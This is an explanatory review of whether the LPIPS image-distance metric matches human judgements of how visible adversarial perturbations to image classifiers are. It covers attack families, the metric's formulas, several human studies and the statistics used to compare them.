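# LPIPS and human judgements of how visible adversarial perturbations are

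## LPIPS, adversarial perturbations and how visibility is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a change made to an image to cause a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, to make a mistake. Many of these changes are so slight that a person sees nothing odd in the altered image. Attackers can add noise to the pixels, warp the picture or shift its colours, and attacks that change images in the same way form an attack family. Within each family, researchers set a bound, which is the largest change the attack may make.

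Each family of attacks has its own units. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, ran a pixel-noise attack at a bound of 8/255, which limits the change in any colour value, and a warping attack at a bound of 0.05, which limits how far parts of the picture may move. These two numbers do not show which change people notice more. A single distance between images that tracked human vision would make the attacks comparable, because the more noticeable change would produce the larger distance from the original.

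LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) is a candidate measure of how visible an adversarial perturbation is. It is a distance between two images, calculated from the internal activations of a neural network, which are the numbers the network's layers produce as it processes a picture. Only human judgements can establish whether this distance reflects what people see, and attack designers often don't collect them. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature on attacks without pixel bounds and found many papers that never assessed image quality and others that relied on automated metrics alone.

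### What each attack family changes

The simplest attacks add noise to pixel values. An L-infinity bound caps the largest change to any single value. If colour values range from 0 to 255, a bound of 8/255 allows every value to change at once by up to 8. An L2 bound caps the square root of the summed squares of the changes, so an attacker can concentrate the changes in one corner and leave the rest of the picture alone.

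L2 distance can also be computed between any two images of the same size, so it is an obvious first choice for a common scale, but it has well-known failures. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) points out that shifting a picture by one pixel produces a large L2 distance, although people see the same picture. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) notes that people easily notice blur even though it produces only a small L2 distance.

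Xiao and colleagues' StAdv attack exploits the first of those failures by moving colours around instead of altering them. A flow field assigns a small displacement to each output pixel, which takes its colour from the displaced position in the original image. If that position falls between pixels, the attack blends the four nearest. The attacker optimises the field until the classifier errs, penalising differences between neighbouring displacements to keep the warp smooth.

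ReColorAdv, which Laidlaw and Feizi introduced in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), changes an image's colours without moving its pixels. It applies one function from colours to colours across the whole image, so two pixels of the same blue become the same slightly different blue wherever they are. JPEG attacks, from Daniel Kang and colleagues' *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), alter the frequency coefficients that JPEG compression uses to encode an image, which changes the pixels when the image is decoded. The same paper includes attacks that one would expect people to notice. Fog and Snow cover parts of the image with simulated weather, and Gabor overlays a striped noise texture. The attacker optimises the parameters of all three.

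Attacks from each of these families can fool a classifier. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this in their slides with a photograph of an American dipper, a small bird. After L-infinity, L2, warping and recolouring attacks, the classifier's labels for the photograph include academic gown, Siberian husky and hook.

More recent attacks drop pixel bounds. Some recolour only regions that look natural in many colours, such as a background wall, and leave faces and sky unchanged. Diffusion-based attacks convert the image into the compressed internal code of a diffusion model, a type of image generator, then alter the code slightly and decode it. A small change to the code can change the content of the picture, and Fazlija and colleagues observe that the resulting pixel changes are unbounded even when the attacker bounds the change to the code.

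### How LPIPS compares two images

LPIPS compares two images using a pretrained convolutional network, called the backbone, which has usually been trained to classify photographs. Zhang and colleagues used AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet. The two images go through the backbone separately. Each layer produces a grid of positions covering the image, with a list of numbers at every position. Each number comes from one channel, which detects some kind of visual pattern.

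The next step is to normalise. At each position, LPIPS divides the list by its own length, so that every list becomes a vector of length one. What remains is the mix of patterns at that spot, without the overall strength of the response. LPIPS then subtracts one image's vector from the other's, position by position and layer by layer, and multiplies each channel's difference by a weight. It squares the results and adds them up, averages over the positions in a layer, and sums over the layers. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues:

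$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\|\,w_l\odot(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw})\right\|_2^2$$

Here *x* is the original image and *x*₀ the changed one, *l* runs over the layers, and *H* and *W* are the height and width of a layer's grid. The ŷ terms are the normalised vectors at position (*h*, *w*), *w*ₗ contains layer *l*'s channel weights, and the circled dot means multiplication channel by channel.

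The "learned" in the name refers to the weights. Zhang and colleagues fitted them to human judgements with the backbone fixed, and kept them non-negative because a larger difference in a channel should never bring two images closer together. The AlexNet version has 1,152 of these weights, and about half ended up at exactly zero. The share of zeros falls with each layer, from 79.7% in the first to 27.7% in the fifth. If every weight is set to one, the squared difference at each position equals 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two vectors, so the unweighted version amounts to a cosine distance.

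Laidlaw and colleagues use that unweighted version, and then take a square root. They divide each layer's normalised activations by the square root of its number of positions, string all the layers together into one long vector φ(*x*), and measure the ordinary straight-line distance:

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\left\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\right\|_2$$

This is the square root of Zhang's formula with all weights equal to one. Without weights to fit, researchers don't need to collect human judgements, and they can use any convolutional classifier as a backbone, including the one under attack.

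Both quantities are called LPIPS, but their values are not interchangeable. Taking the root turns an unweighted squared distance of 0.04 into 0.2, and 0.25 into 0.5. With learned weights no conversion exists, because the weights change how much each layer counts. Taking the root preserves the ranking of individual image pairs but can change the ranking of averages. Suppose one attack produces squared distances of 0.01 and 0.25 on two images, and another produces 0.12 on both. The first attack has the larger average before the root (0.13 against 0.12) and the smaller average after it (0.30 against about 0.35).

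LPIPS distances also depend on the backbone. Laidlaw and colleagues found that distances from AlexNet tend to be about twice those from ResNet-50, a deeper network. A threshold is therefore meaningful only for the formula and backbone that produced it. This applies to the threshold of 0.5 that *R-LPIPS* (2023) takes from a 2021 paper as the value above which people can see a difference.

### The original human validation

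Zhang and colleagues tested LPIPS on a dataset of about 484,000 human judgements of image patches measuring 64 by 64 pixels. They chose patches partly to keep people's attention on low-level appearance rather than what the picture shows. The distortions came from three sources. The first was ordinary image editing, with 20 operations that covered shifts in lightness and colour, several kinds of noise, blur, warps and JPEG compression, plus 308 combinations of two operations in sequence. The second was a set of 96 neural networks that reproduced images with characteristic flaws. The third was the output of real software for tasks such as enlarging images and removing blur from video.

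In the main task, participants saw an original patch and two distorted versions and picked the version closer to the original. A metric picks the version with the smaller distance to the original, and its score is its average agreement with the human answers. If four of five people chose the left patch, a metric that also chose left scores 80% for that example. Because people don't always agree, even a human scores well short of 100%.

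| Measure | Image-editing distortions | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 59.9% | 63.2% |
| SSIM, an older metric based on image structure | 60.3% | 63.1% |
| AlexNet, all weights equal | 70.6% | 68.9% |
| AlexNet, learned weights | 73.9% | 69.8% |
| Human | 80.8% | 73.9% |

These numbers are moderate, since chance is 50%. LPIPS closes somewhat more than half of the gap between L2 and a human. The improvement is largest on the image-editing set, which contains the warps and colour shifts that most resemble StAdv and ReColorAdv. Part of that improvement comes from training the learned weights on the same types of distortion, but the version with equal weights had no such training and still beat L2 by more than ten points.

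Zhang and colleagues worried that participants asked which patch is "closer" could decide what closeness means, for example by giving colour more weight than shape. They therefore ran another test, in which people saw an original and a distorted patch one after the other and judged whether the two were the same. Metrics that did well on one test tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.928 across metrics.

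This is encouraging but indirect evidence about adversarial perturbations. Zhang and colleagues chose their distortions without reference to any classifier, whereas an attacker searches for the change that does the most damage. *E-LPIPS* (2019) showed that an attacker who targets LPIPS itself can make it badly wrong. Visibility may also depend on image size, since a warp that looks obvious in a 64-pixel patch may go unnoticed in a full photograph, or the other way round.

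### What people are asked, and what their answers measure

Perceptibility means how often people notice a perturbation under a stated task. The last four words matter, because the number changes with the task.

In a same/different task, the participant sees two images in turn and says whether they are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same timing as Zhang and colleagues, showing one image for a second, a blank for a quarter of a second, then the other image for a second. The blank stops people from spotting a change by the flicker that an immediate switch would cause, so they have to remember the first image.

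In a forced-choice task, participants pick one of two images. When the question is which image was altered, guessing gives 50% correct, so someone who sees the change on half the trials and guesses on the rest scores 75%. Zhang's "which is closer" question has the same form but no right answer, so its scores measure agreement rather than accuracy.

In the SCOOTER study, by contrast, participants rate a single image for signs of modification without ever seeing the original. Fazlija and colleagues define an attack as imperceptible if the average rating of its altered images is within a set tolerance of the average rating of real ones. An attack that repaints a beige wall pale green could easily pass this test but fail a same/different task.

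LPIPS is a full-reference metric, meaning that it compares a changed image with its original. The comparable human task shows people both images. If LPIPS predicts single-image ratings poorly, part of the reason may be that raters aren't asked how far the image is from the original.

People also report differences that are not there. Researchers measure how common these false alarms are with sentinel pairs, which are pairs of identical images mixed in among the rest. In the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, participants called 4.1% of sentinel pairs "different". In Zhang's same/different test, the false-alarm rate was at least 12%. Each participant there saw 40 control pairs, 32 identical and 8 with heavy noise, and answered "same" on 70.4% of them, or about 28. Even if all of those answers were for identical pairs, participants still called about 4 of the 32 identical pairs "different". Participants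 in two studies with the same procedure can thus differ in how readily they answer "different", so the studies' raw percentages are not directly comparable.

Psychologists correct for this with a measure of sensitivity, *d′* (read "d-prime"), which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how willing they are to answer "different":

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

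The hit rate is the share of changed pairs that people call different. The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A *d′* of zero means that people cannot tell changed pairs from identical ones. For the L-infinity attack at 8/255, Laidlaw and colleagues report that participants called 39% of pairs different. With a false-alarm rate of 4.1%, *d′* is *z*(0.39) − *z*(0.041) = −0.28 − (−1.74), or about 1.46. With a false-alarm rate of 12%, the same hit rate would give a *d′* of only about 0.90.

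This formula, the simplest, treats each pair as a single signal that is either present or absent. A model closer to the task assumes that the participant compares two noisy impressions and answers "different" when the gap between them exceeds some cutoff. It gives a *d′* of about 2.5 from the same two percentages. Values of *d′* are comparable only when they are calculated with the same model.

### Correlation over averages and over single images

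To test LPIPS against such data, researchers calculate how closely the distances follow the human responses. Pearson's correlation measures how near the points lie to a straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

with *x* the LPIPS distance, *y* the share of people who notice, and the bars marking averages. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks: replace the smallest value by 1, the next by 2, and so on. It reaches 1 whenever the two quantities always rise together, along a line or along a curve. That suits perceptibility, which flattens out near 100% however large the change becomes. Spearman's correlation over single image pairs also stays the same whether or not one takes the square root of LPIPS, while Pearson's does not.

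The choice between the two coefficients usually matters less than what counts as a point. A condition is one attack at one bound, L-infinity at 8/255 for instance. A condition-level correlation first averages the LPIPS distances and the human responses over all images in each condition, and then correlates the averages, with one point per condition. A per-image correlation has one point for each image. The two can come out very differently, as some invented numbers show. Take three attacks, each at one bound and with three images:

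| Attack (invented data) | LPIPS of the three images | Share who notice | Average LPIPS | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 10%, 40%, 10% | 0.3 | 20% |
| Warping | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 50%, 20%, 50% | 0.4 | 40% |
| Recolouring | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 50%, 80%, 50% | 0.5 | 60% |

The three averages lie exactly on a line, so the condition-level correlation is 1. Within each attack the correlation is 0, so knowing which of two noisy images has the larger LPIPS distance doesn't help guess which one people notice more. Pooling all nine images gives a per-image correlation of 0.34, which comes entirely from the differences between the attacks.

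To show whether warping at 0.05 is on average more visible than noise at 8/255, LPIPS has to track human judgements across conditions. For an attack or defence that keeps every image within a fixed LPIPS distance of its original, it also has to track them for individual images.

Noise in the human judgements can also weaken a per-image correlation. If five people judge an image and each has a 40% chance of noticing the perturbation, the observed share has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. With 700 independent answers for a whole condition, it is under 2. The noise from so few judgements per image lowers the per-image correlation even for a perfect metric. Averaging removes most of this noise, but it also removes real differences between images, and the correlation of 0.94 that Laidlaw and colleagues report for LPIPS is between averages.

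## Early human tests of pixel norms and deep features, 2018–2019

Correlation is a fairly weak test, since points can lie near a line without lying on it. Researchers had earlier tried a stricter test, based on the idea that if a distance matches human vision, every kind of change should become visible at the same distance from the original. For example, someone who first notices noise at a distance of 10 should also first notice a coloured spot at 10.

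Psychologists call a change that a person can only just see a just-noticeable difference. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) let people strengthen different changes to a photograph until they noticed them, then measured how far each just-noticeable image was from the original. A correct metric would give the same distance for all the just-noticeable versions of one photograph. That distance may differ between photographs, and the test doesn't require knowing it in advance.

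Their main target was the family of pixel p-norms, which includes L2 and L-infinity. If δᵢ is the change to colour value *i*, the p-norm of a perturbation is

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With *p* = 1, the L*p* norm of a perturbation is the total change, and *p* = 2 gives L2. As *p* grows, the largest single change counts for more, and at infinity the norm equals that change. L0, by convention, is the number of values that changed. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used these norms in attacks. Half of the 27 used them because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

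### How participants marked the point of visibility

The experiment used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Each was 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 values in all. Sen and colleagues changed each photograph in ten ways. Eight were simple patterns that shifted a chosen set of values by the same amount, raising those below 128 and lowering the rest to keep them in range. The patterns differed in how many values they changed (1, 288, 30,603 or all), in whether they changed only red or all three colours, and in shape (a box in the centre, scattered dots or the area around the animal's eyes).

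The other two changes were noise patterns from real attacks on the image classifier Inception V3. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates its noise in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) refines it over many steps.

Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They saw the original photograph and pressed the right arrow key to strengthen the change by one step, or the left arrow key to undo a step. They submitted the picture when it looked just noticeably different. They had to remember the original, but could step back to see it again. For the eight simple patterns, anyone who still saw no difference at the maximum shift of 128 could give up.

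Each person completed 34 trials: the ten changes to each of the three photographs, plus four attention checks. In each check, the picture stayed the same until step 20, then suddenly became very noisy. Sen and colleagues kept only people who stopped between steps 18 and 22 on all four checks, leaving 42 of the 68 recruited.

None of the ten changes warped the picture or recoloured it the way ReColorAdv does, so the experiment tested pixel norms on the kind of change they were designed to measure.

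### Unequal distances for equally visible changes

Each row of the table compares two changes to the same photograph, both at the point where people just noticed them.

| Measure | Photograph | One just-noticeable change | Median distance | Another just-noticeable change | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Panda | FGSM noise | 1,068,581 | 96 scattered pixels | 8,928 |
| L2 | Macaw | PGD noise | about 1,049 | All values shifted | about 4,402 |
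| L-infinity | Cat | Box of 8 by 12 pixels | 35 | Box of 101 by 101 pixels | 12 |
| Inception V3 embedding, L2 | Macaw | PGD noise | 13.6 | 288 scattered red values | 1.8 |

The L1 distances at which people noticed the scattered pixels and the FGSM noise differ by a factor of about 120. The distance for the scattered pixels was 8,928, with 288 values each moved by 31. The FGSM noise moved the average value by only about 4, but it covered the whole picture. L2 fails in a different way. People tolerated a shift of about 8.5 in every value towards the middle of the scale, which slightly flattens the photograph's contrast, but they noticed PGD noise at a typical change of about 2.

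L-infinity measures only the largest change to any value, so it can't explain why people spot a large box sooner than a small one. L0 can be ruled out without any calculation, because each pattern changes the same number of values at every strength, but people see it only once it is strong enough.

These comparisons rule out four particular norms. To rule out every other value of *p*, Sen and colleagues compared patterns that change the same number of values. If a pattern shifts *s* values by an amount *a*, its p-norm is

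$$\|\delta\|_p=a\,s^{1/p}$$

People noticed patterns with the same *s* at different strengths. No p-norm predicts this, because two such patterns can have equal norms only if they also have the same *a*. On the cat, the median strength was 62 for 288 scattered red values and 37 for 288 red values around the eyes. On the panda, it was 57.5 for red changes to 288 pixels and 31 for changes to all three colours of 96 pixels. People also noticed the large box on the panda at a median strength of 6 and the change to the entire picture only at 9.5, although under a p-norm the smaller area should never be easier to see. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the box stood out against the black-and-white animal.

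Two other measures, earth mover's distance and SSIM, did no better. Earth mover's distance treats two images as histograms and calculates the least work needed to turn one into the other. On the cat, it differed sharply between a just-noticeable small box and a just-noticeable change to the whole picture. On the panda, SSIM differed sharply between just-noticeable FGSM noise and a just-noticeable change to the whole picture. If the two changes in each comparison had the same distribution of distances, gaps this large would arise by chance with a probability of 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ for earth mover's distance and 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ for SSIM.

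Sen and colleagues also ranked the measures, since an imperfect metric can still be a useful approximation. For each photograph, they calculated the spread of the just-noticeable distances and divided it by the photograph's distance from an all-black image, to put the measures on a common scale. The pixel 3-norm ranked first.

This ranking depends heavily on the black image. Suppose just-noticeable changes have distances of 1 to 9 under metric A and 90 to 110 under metric B, and the black image has a distance of 1,000 under both. Metric A ranks higher, even though its thresholds vary ninefold and metric B's vary by about a fifth. Dividing by the average just-noticeable distance instead would reverse the order. The evidence that no p-norm passes the equal-distance test is much stronger than the evidence that the 3-norm comes closest.

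### The embedding was not LPIPS

Sen and colleagues conclude that deep-network representations do not match human judgements of just-noticeable change. They tested one representation, the last hidden layer of Inception V3, which describes a whole image with 2,048 numbers. They measured ordinary p-norm distances between these representations. In the table, the L2 distance for PGD noise is more than seven times that for equally visible red dots.

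LPIPS instead compares normalised activations from several layers, position by position, and weights the results. In the original version, Zhang and colleagues fitted these weights to human judgements. These differences matter for perceptibility because a classifier's last layer mainly has to represent what the picture shows, while the earlier layers that LPIPS includes keep more information about edges, colours and fine texture.

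The choice of network also made the test unusually hard. Both attacks targeted Inception V3, the same network that supplied the embedding, and its prediction depends on the image only through its last hidden layer. Noise designed to change the prediction therefore has to move the embedding, whereas the red dots were not designed to do so. This probably explains much of the gap between 13.6 and 1.8, and another network's embedding might have given a smaller gap. The same difficulty could affect LPIPS when its backbone is the network under attack, but Sen and colleagues did not run LPIPS on their images.

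A metric can fail the equal-distance test and still be useful. With enough participants, even small mismatches become statistically detectable, and a metric whose thresholds vary somewhat between kinds of change can still correlate strongly with visibility over a wide range of strengths.

### Equal distances, different appearances

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) kept the Lp distance between images roughly fixed and checked whether the images still looked alike.

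Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. Each person labelled 25 images, choosing from ten categories. The images were handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or photographs of animals and vehicles of 32 by 32 pixels. Some participants saw only originals, others saw images altered to fool a classifier, and others saw images altered to mislead people too. No participant compared two images directly. The researchers reasoned that if separate groups disagree about what an original and its altered version show, the two cannot look alike.

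| Norm and size of change | Originals labelled correctly | Altered to fool the classifier only | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4–5% of pixels on average (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, distance 6 (photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1 (photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team made the misleading digits by hand in photo-editing software, changing 4.48% of the pixels on average. The automated attack changed slightly more, 4.90%, and people could still read its digits. For the photographs, Sharif and colleagues used SSIM to guide the attack. They produced two sets of images at the same L2 distance or under the same L-infinity limit, one with high structural similarity to the originals and one with low similarity. People misidentified the low-similarity images far more often.

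These images are close in norm but visibly changed. The effect is large, but it doesn't show that the usual bounds allow changes this drastic, because the L-infinity limit of 0.1 is about three times the 8/255 that Laidlaw and colleagues used. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower limits might make it impossible to mislead people, while also blocking some successful attacks.

Labelling accuracy is also a crude measure of perceptibility. Sen and colleagues object that people notice small changes in an image long before they mistake what it shows. The 97% accuracy on altered digits shows that people could read them, but it is little evidence of whether they saw the stray pixels.

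Sharif and colleagues illustrated the opposite failure, in which images far apart in norm look alike, with earlier work by Engstrom and colleagues, who fooled classifiers with slight rotations and shifts. In the two examples Sharif and colleagues measured, at least 3,010 of 3,072 colour values had changed. The L2 distance was at least 15.83, more than twice the distance at which their own altered photographs misled many participants. They ran no new human test of these examples, though the similarity is obvious.

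### Conflicting evidence on SSIM

Sharif and colleagues found counterexamples to SSIM, which is an obvious replacement for pixel norms if those fail in both directions. The steering experiment suggests that SSIM captures something L2 misses, but a horse and its slightly transformed copy scored only 0.36, where 1 means identical. Two portraits that differed by a face swap between the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig scored 0.95, higher than the 0.87 between a portrait and a noisy copy of itself.

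A laboratory study, *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019), reached a much more favourable result. Eighteen people viewed 360 altered images, made from 12 photographs using six attacks at five strengths each. Each image appeared next to its original on a calibrated screen, and participants rated the change from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). Across the images, SSIM had a Spearman correlation of 0.939 with the average ratings. Most Apparent Distortion, a metric designed to model how people judge both faint and obvious flaws, reached 0.973. The study compared fifteen metrics, but LPIPS was not one of them.

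This is consistent with SSIM's failure in the equal-distance test. All six attacks add noise to pixels, at strengths ranging from invisible to very annoying. For FGSM, the largest setting was 200 times the smallest. A metric can correlate well on such images by separating weak noise from strong noise. Sen and colleagues compared only changes at the edge of visibility, which looked quite different from one another. A high correlation within one attack family is therefore weak evidence that a metric can compare noise with warping or recolouring.

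At the end of 2019, researchers still used pixel norms despite distrusting them. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) measures its own attacks with the 2-norm, although it treats it as known that no p-norm is appropriate for measuring imperceptibility and that SSIM is limited too.

### LPIPS applied to attacks without new human data

Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) had already used LPIPS in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* to score attacks that combine pixel noise with warping. They suspected that a little of each would fool a classifier more often than a lot of either, and be harder to see. This is plausible because warping has little effect on a flat background, where neighbouring pixels are alike, but a strong effect along edges, while noise works in both places.

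They trained a classifier of 32-by-32-pixel photographs to resist both kinds of change, then attacked it. The LPIPS values below are averages multiplied by 1,000.

| Noise limit (out of 255) | Displacement limit (pixels) | Classifier accuracy | LPIPS × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 36.09% | 2.83 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 24.30% | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 22.81% | 2.63 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 9.74% | 4.13 |

Combining the noise with a displacement of up to 0.4 pixels made the attack considerably stronger and slightly reduced its LPIPS distance. In another experiment, Jordan and colleagues had the attacker minimise LPIPS directly. The resulting distance was about a third lower when the attacker could warp the image as well as add noise.

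They describe the combined attacks as harder to perceive, but they collected no human judgements and relied instead on the human study by Zhang and colleagues, which had not covered adversarial perturbations. They also note that SSIM gave similar results, which suggested to them that the findings did not depend on the metric. SSIM does rank all six combinations of limits they report in the same order as LPIPS. That agreement can't replace human evidence, particularly because some of the attacks warp the image and SSIM is known to be too sensitive to small geometric changes.

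Jordan and colleagues' conclusion depends on LPIPS rating the visibility of a warp relative to noise roughly as people do. In the table, a warp of up to 1.6 pixels has nearly twice the LPIPS distance of noise at 8/255, but they did not ask anyone whether the warp was easier to see.

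## The 2020 study: fourteen attacks and a choice between two images

In June 2020, the first version of *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, by Laidlaw and colleagues, reported a single experiment in which people saw images altered by fourteen attacks that used noise, warping and recolouring. The published paper replaced this experiment with a smaller study in which people judged whether two images were the same. The correlation of 0.94 comes from the smaller study.

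The experiment had to justify a substitution. Laidlaw and colleagues call a perturbation imperceptible if

$$d^*(x,\tilde x)\le \epsilon^*$$

where *x* is the original image, *x̃* is the altered one, *d*\* is how different the two look to people, and *ε*\* is the point at which the difference becomes visible. Nobody can calculate *d*\*, so they replace it with LPIPS. They note that *ε*\* may vary from image to image, whereas their LPIPS bound is the same for every image.

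### How the experiment worked

Ten of the attacks came from *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, which uses them to score how well a classifier resists attacks not used in its training. Three add pixel noise limited by the L1, L2 or L-infinity norm, and three apply the same limits to changes in JPEG coefficients. The other four are Fog, Snow, Gabor and Elastic; Elastic bends the image with a smooth warp. Laidlaw and colleagues added StAdv, ReColorAdv and two attacks of their own, which search within a fixed LPIPS distance for a change that causes misclassification.

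The photographs came from ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth category of ImageNet. Participants on Mechanical Turk saw an original and its altered version for two seconds and chose which was the original. The perceptibility of a condition is the share of correct answers, so guessing would produce a score of 50%.

Laidlaw and colleagues used fourteen attacks at three bounds, but left out five of the 42 combinations because the changes were too visible. For the remaining 37, they collected 37,000 answers on 7,400 image pairs, an average of 200 pairs per combination and five answers per pair.

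If the answers are independent and nobody can see the perturbations in a condition, then nineteen times out of twenty, between about 47% and 53% of the answers will be correct. For a single pair, though, five guesses have a 1 in 32 chance of all being right, so the perturbation would appear perfectly visible in about six of the condition's 200 pairs. The design is therefore much better for comparing conditions than for comparing individual images.

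In a same/different task, the score can depend on how readily people answer "different". The forced choice also avoids this problem, because everyone must pick one image.

### LPIPS compared with L2 and SSIM

L2 distance had a correlation of 0.58 with perceptibility, and SSIM had 0.68. LPIPS did better with each of the three normally trained backbones, ranging from 0.81 for VGG-16 to 0.85. The text lists AlexNet as the best, at 0.84, but the highest value in the table is 0.85. The 0.85 is most likely AlexNet's and the 0.84 ResNet-50's, but a difference of 0.01 has no practical importance.

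The study calculates perceptibility as a share over a whole condition, so these correlations are across conditions and use at most 37 data points. Squaring them gives the share of the variation between conditions that a straight line accounts for, which is about 72% for the best LPIPS backbone and 34% for L2.

The estimates are rough because there are so few points. The usual 95% confidence interval is about 0.73 to 0.92 for a correlation of 0.85, and about 0.32 to 0.76 for one of 0.58. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the conditions are independent, and the same attack at two bounds produces similar-looking changes. But all the metrics were tested on the same conditions, so the slight overlap between the intervals doesn't mean that LPIPS beat L2 by luck. The three normally trained backbones are too close to rank.

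The test was harder for AlexNet than for the other backbones because up to six of the 37 conditions came from the two LPIPS-bounded attacks, which used AlexNet to measure distance. If LPIPS with AlexNet underrates some kind of visible change, those attacks can exploit the error, and the resulting images would lower AlexNet's correlation. AlexNet still had one of the two highest correlations.

### Which changes people could pick out

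The appendix lists a small, a medium and a large bound for each attack, with the perceptibility at each. The table has five empty entries, all for Fog, Gabor and Snow. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that none of the bounds in the original work on these attacks was imperceptible enough to use there. In that sense, these three attacks were the easiest to see.

The other eleven attacks, including Elastic, StAdv, ReColorAdv, the JPEG attacks and pixel noise, have all three bounds. Their visibility depends heavily on the bound, so saying that warping is more visible than noise, for example, makes little sense without giving a bound for each.

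The missing bounds also show that "small", "medium" and "large" refer to levels of visibility. If they had meant the lower, middle and upper parts of an attack's own range, every attack would have had all three. Fog, Gabor and Snow have no bound at some levels, so they can't be matched with other attacks there. For the other attacks, bounds with the same label can match only approximately. With 1,000 independent answers for each, two conditions with true scores of 60% will often differ by two percentage points in the data, and occasionally by more than four.

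Two attacks with the same score on this task are equally good at hiding which image is the original, but people may still notice one of them more often.

### Noticing a change without knowing which image is original

To answer correctly without guessing, a participant has to see that the images differ and also know which of them is altered. Let *n* be the share of trials on which people notice a difference, and *q* the share of those trials on which they then pick the original. If they guess on the rest, the expected score is

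$$p=nq+\frac{1-n}{2}$$

When it is obvious which image was altered, *q* is 1 and the score depends only on how often people notice the change. But when the altered image looks as natural as the original, *q* is one half and the score is 50%, no matter how often people notice the change.

Coarse noise on a clear sky looks like damage, so anyone who sees it will probably know which image to reject. Recolouring is different. If one photograph shows a slightly bluer car than the other, a participant may see the difference at once and have no idea which blue is the original. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter:

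| Attack (invented data) | People notice a difference | Those who notice pick the original | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 30% | 95% | 63.5% |
| Recolouring | 80% | 55% | 54% |

People notice the recolouring far more often, but the noise gets the higher perceptibility score. The score can fall below 50% if the altered picture looks better than the original, for instance because its colours are richer.

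Rearranging the formula shows that the share who notice must be at least 2*p* − 1, since *q* can't exceed 1. A score of 80% means people noticed the change on at least 60% of trials, while a score of 50% sets no minimum. High scores in the June 2020 study are therefore good evidence that people saw the change, but low scores are weak evidence that they did not.

The worry about natural-looking changes applies only partly to Fog and Snow. Real photographs often contain both, but people could still tell which image was altered often enough for some of the standard bounds to count as too visible. Slight recolouring and warping leave fewer clues. For example, a car door with slightly too much curve still looks plausible.

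This matters for the correlations because LPIPS measures how far apart two images are, regardless of which one looks original. Suppose LPIPS gives a recoloured image a large distance, and people notice the change but can't tell which version is the original. Their low score then counts against LPIPS, even though the large distance correctly reflected a visible change. The same can happen with L2, which also gives large distances to many recoloured and warped images, so some of L2's poor result may come from the task. The task can also make a metric look better than it is, if the metric gives recolouring a small distance that happens to match a misleadingly low score. The correlations alone can't show which of these effects was larger.

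Forced choices can also reflect differences that people are not aware of seeing. Google DeepMind (2024) describes an experiment in which participants saw two altered versions of a picture, neither of which looked anything like a cat, and had to say which was more cat-like. They typically felt they were choosing at random, but their choices differed reliably from chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. Laidlaw and colleagues asked a different question, but the result suggests that a score slightly above 50% need not mean that anyone consciously saw a change.

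How much people know about the attack probably affects *q* as well. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) surveyed 330 people recruited through Prolific, who judged whether each of 50 images was perturbed. Before starting, they saw an unaltered image and one with L-infinity noise at 8/255, so they knew what to look for. The 50 images were ten photographs, each shown unaltered and at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, so 40 were perturbed. Someone who always answered "perturbed" would be right 80% of the time, compared with 50% in the June 2020 task.

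### Adversarially trained backbones agree less with people

The same 2020 experiment tested LPIPS with backbones that had been through adversarial training. In this defence, researchers attack a classifier while it is learning and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. The correlations dropped sharply:

| Training of the backbone | Correlation with perceptibility |
|---|---|
| Normal (three networks) | 0.81–0.85 |
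| Against L-infinity attacks | 0.70 |
| Against L2 attacks | 0.66 |
| Against LPIPS-bounded attacks, distance measured by the network itself | 0.62 |
| Against LPIPS-bounded attacks, distance measured by AlexNet | 0.61 |

All four adversarially trained backbones still beat L2, but three did worse than SSIM. Laidlaw and colleagues trained ResNet-50s, so the closest comparison is with the normally trained ResNet-50, which scored about 0.84.

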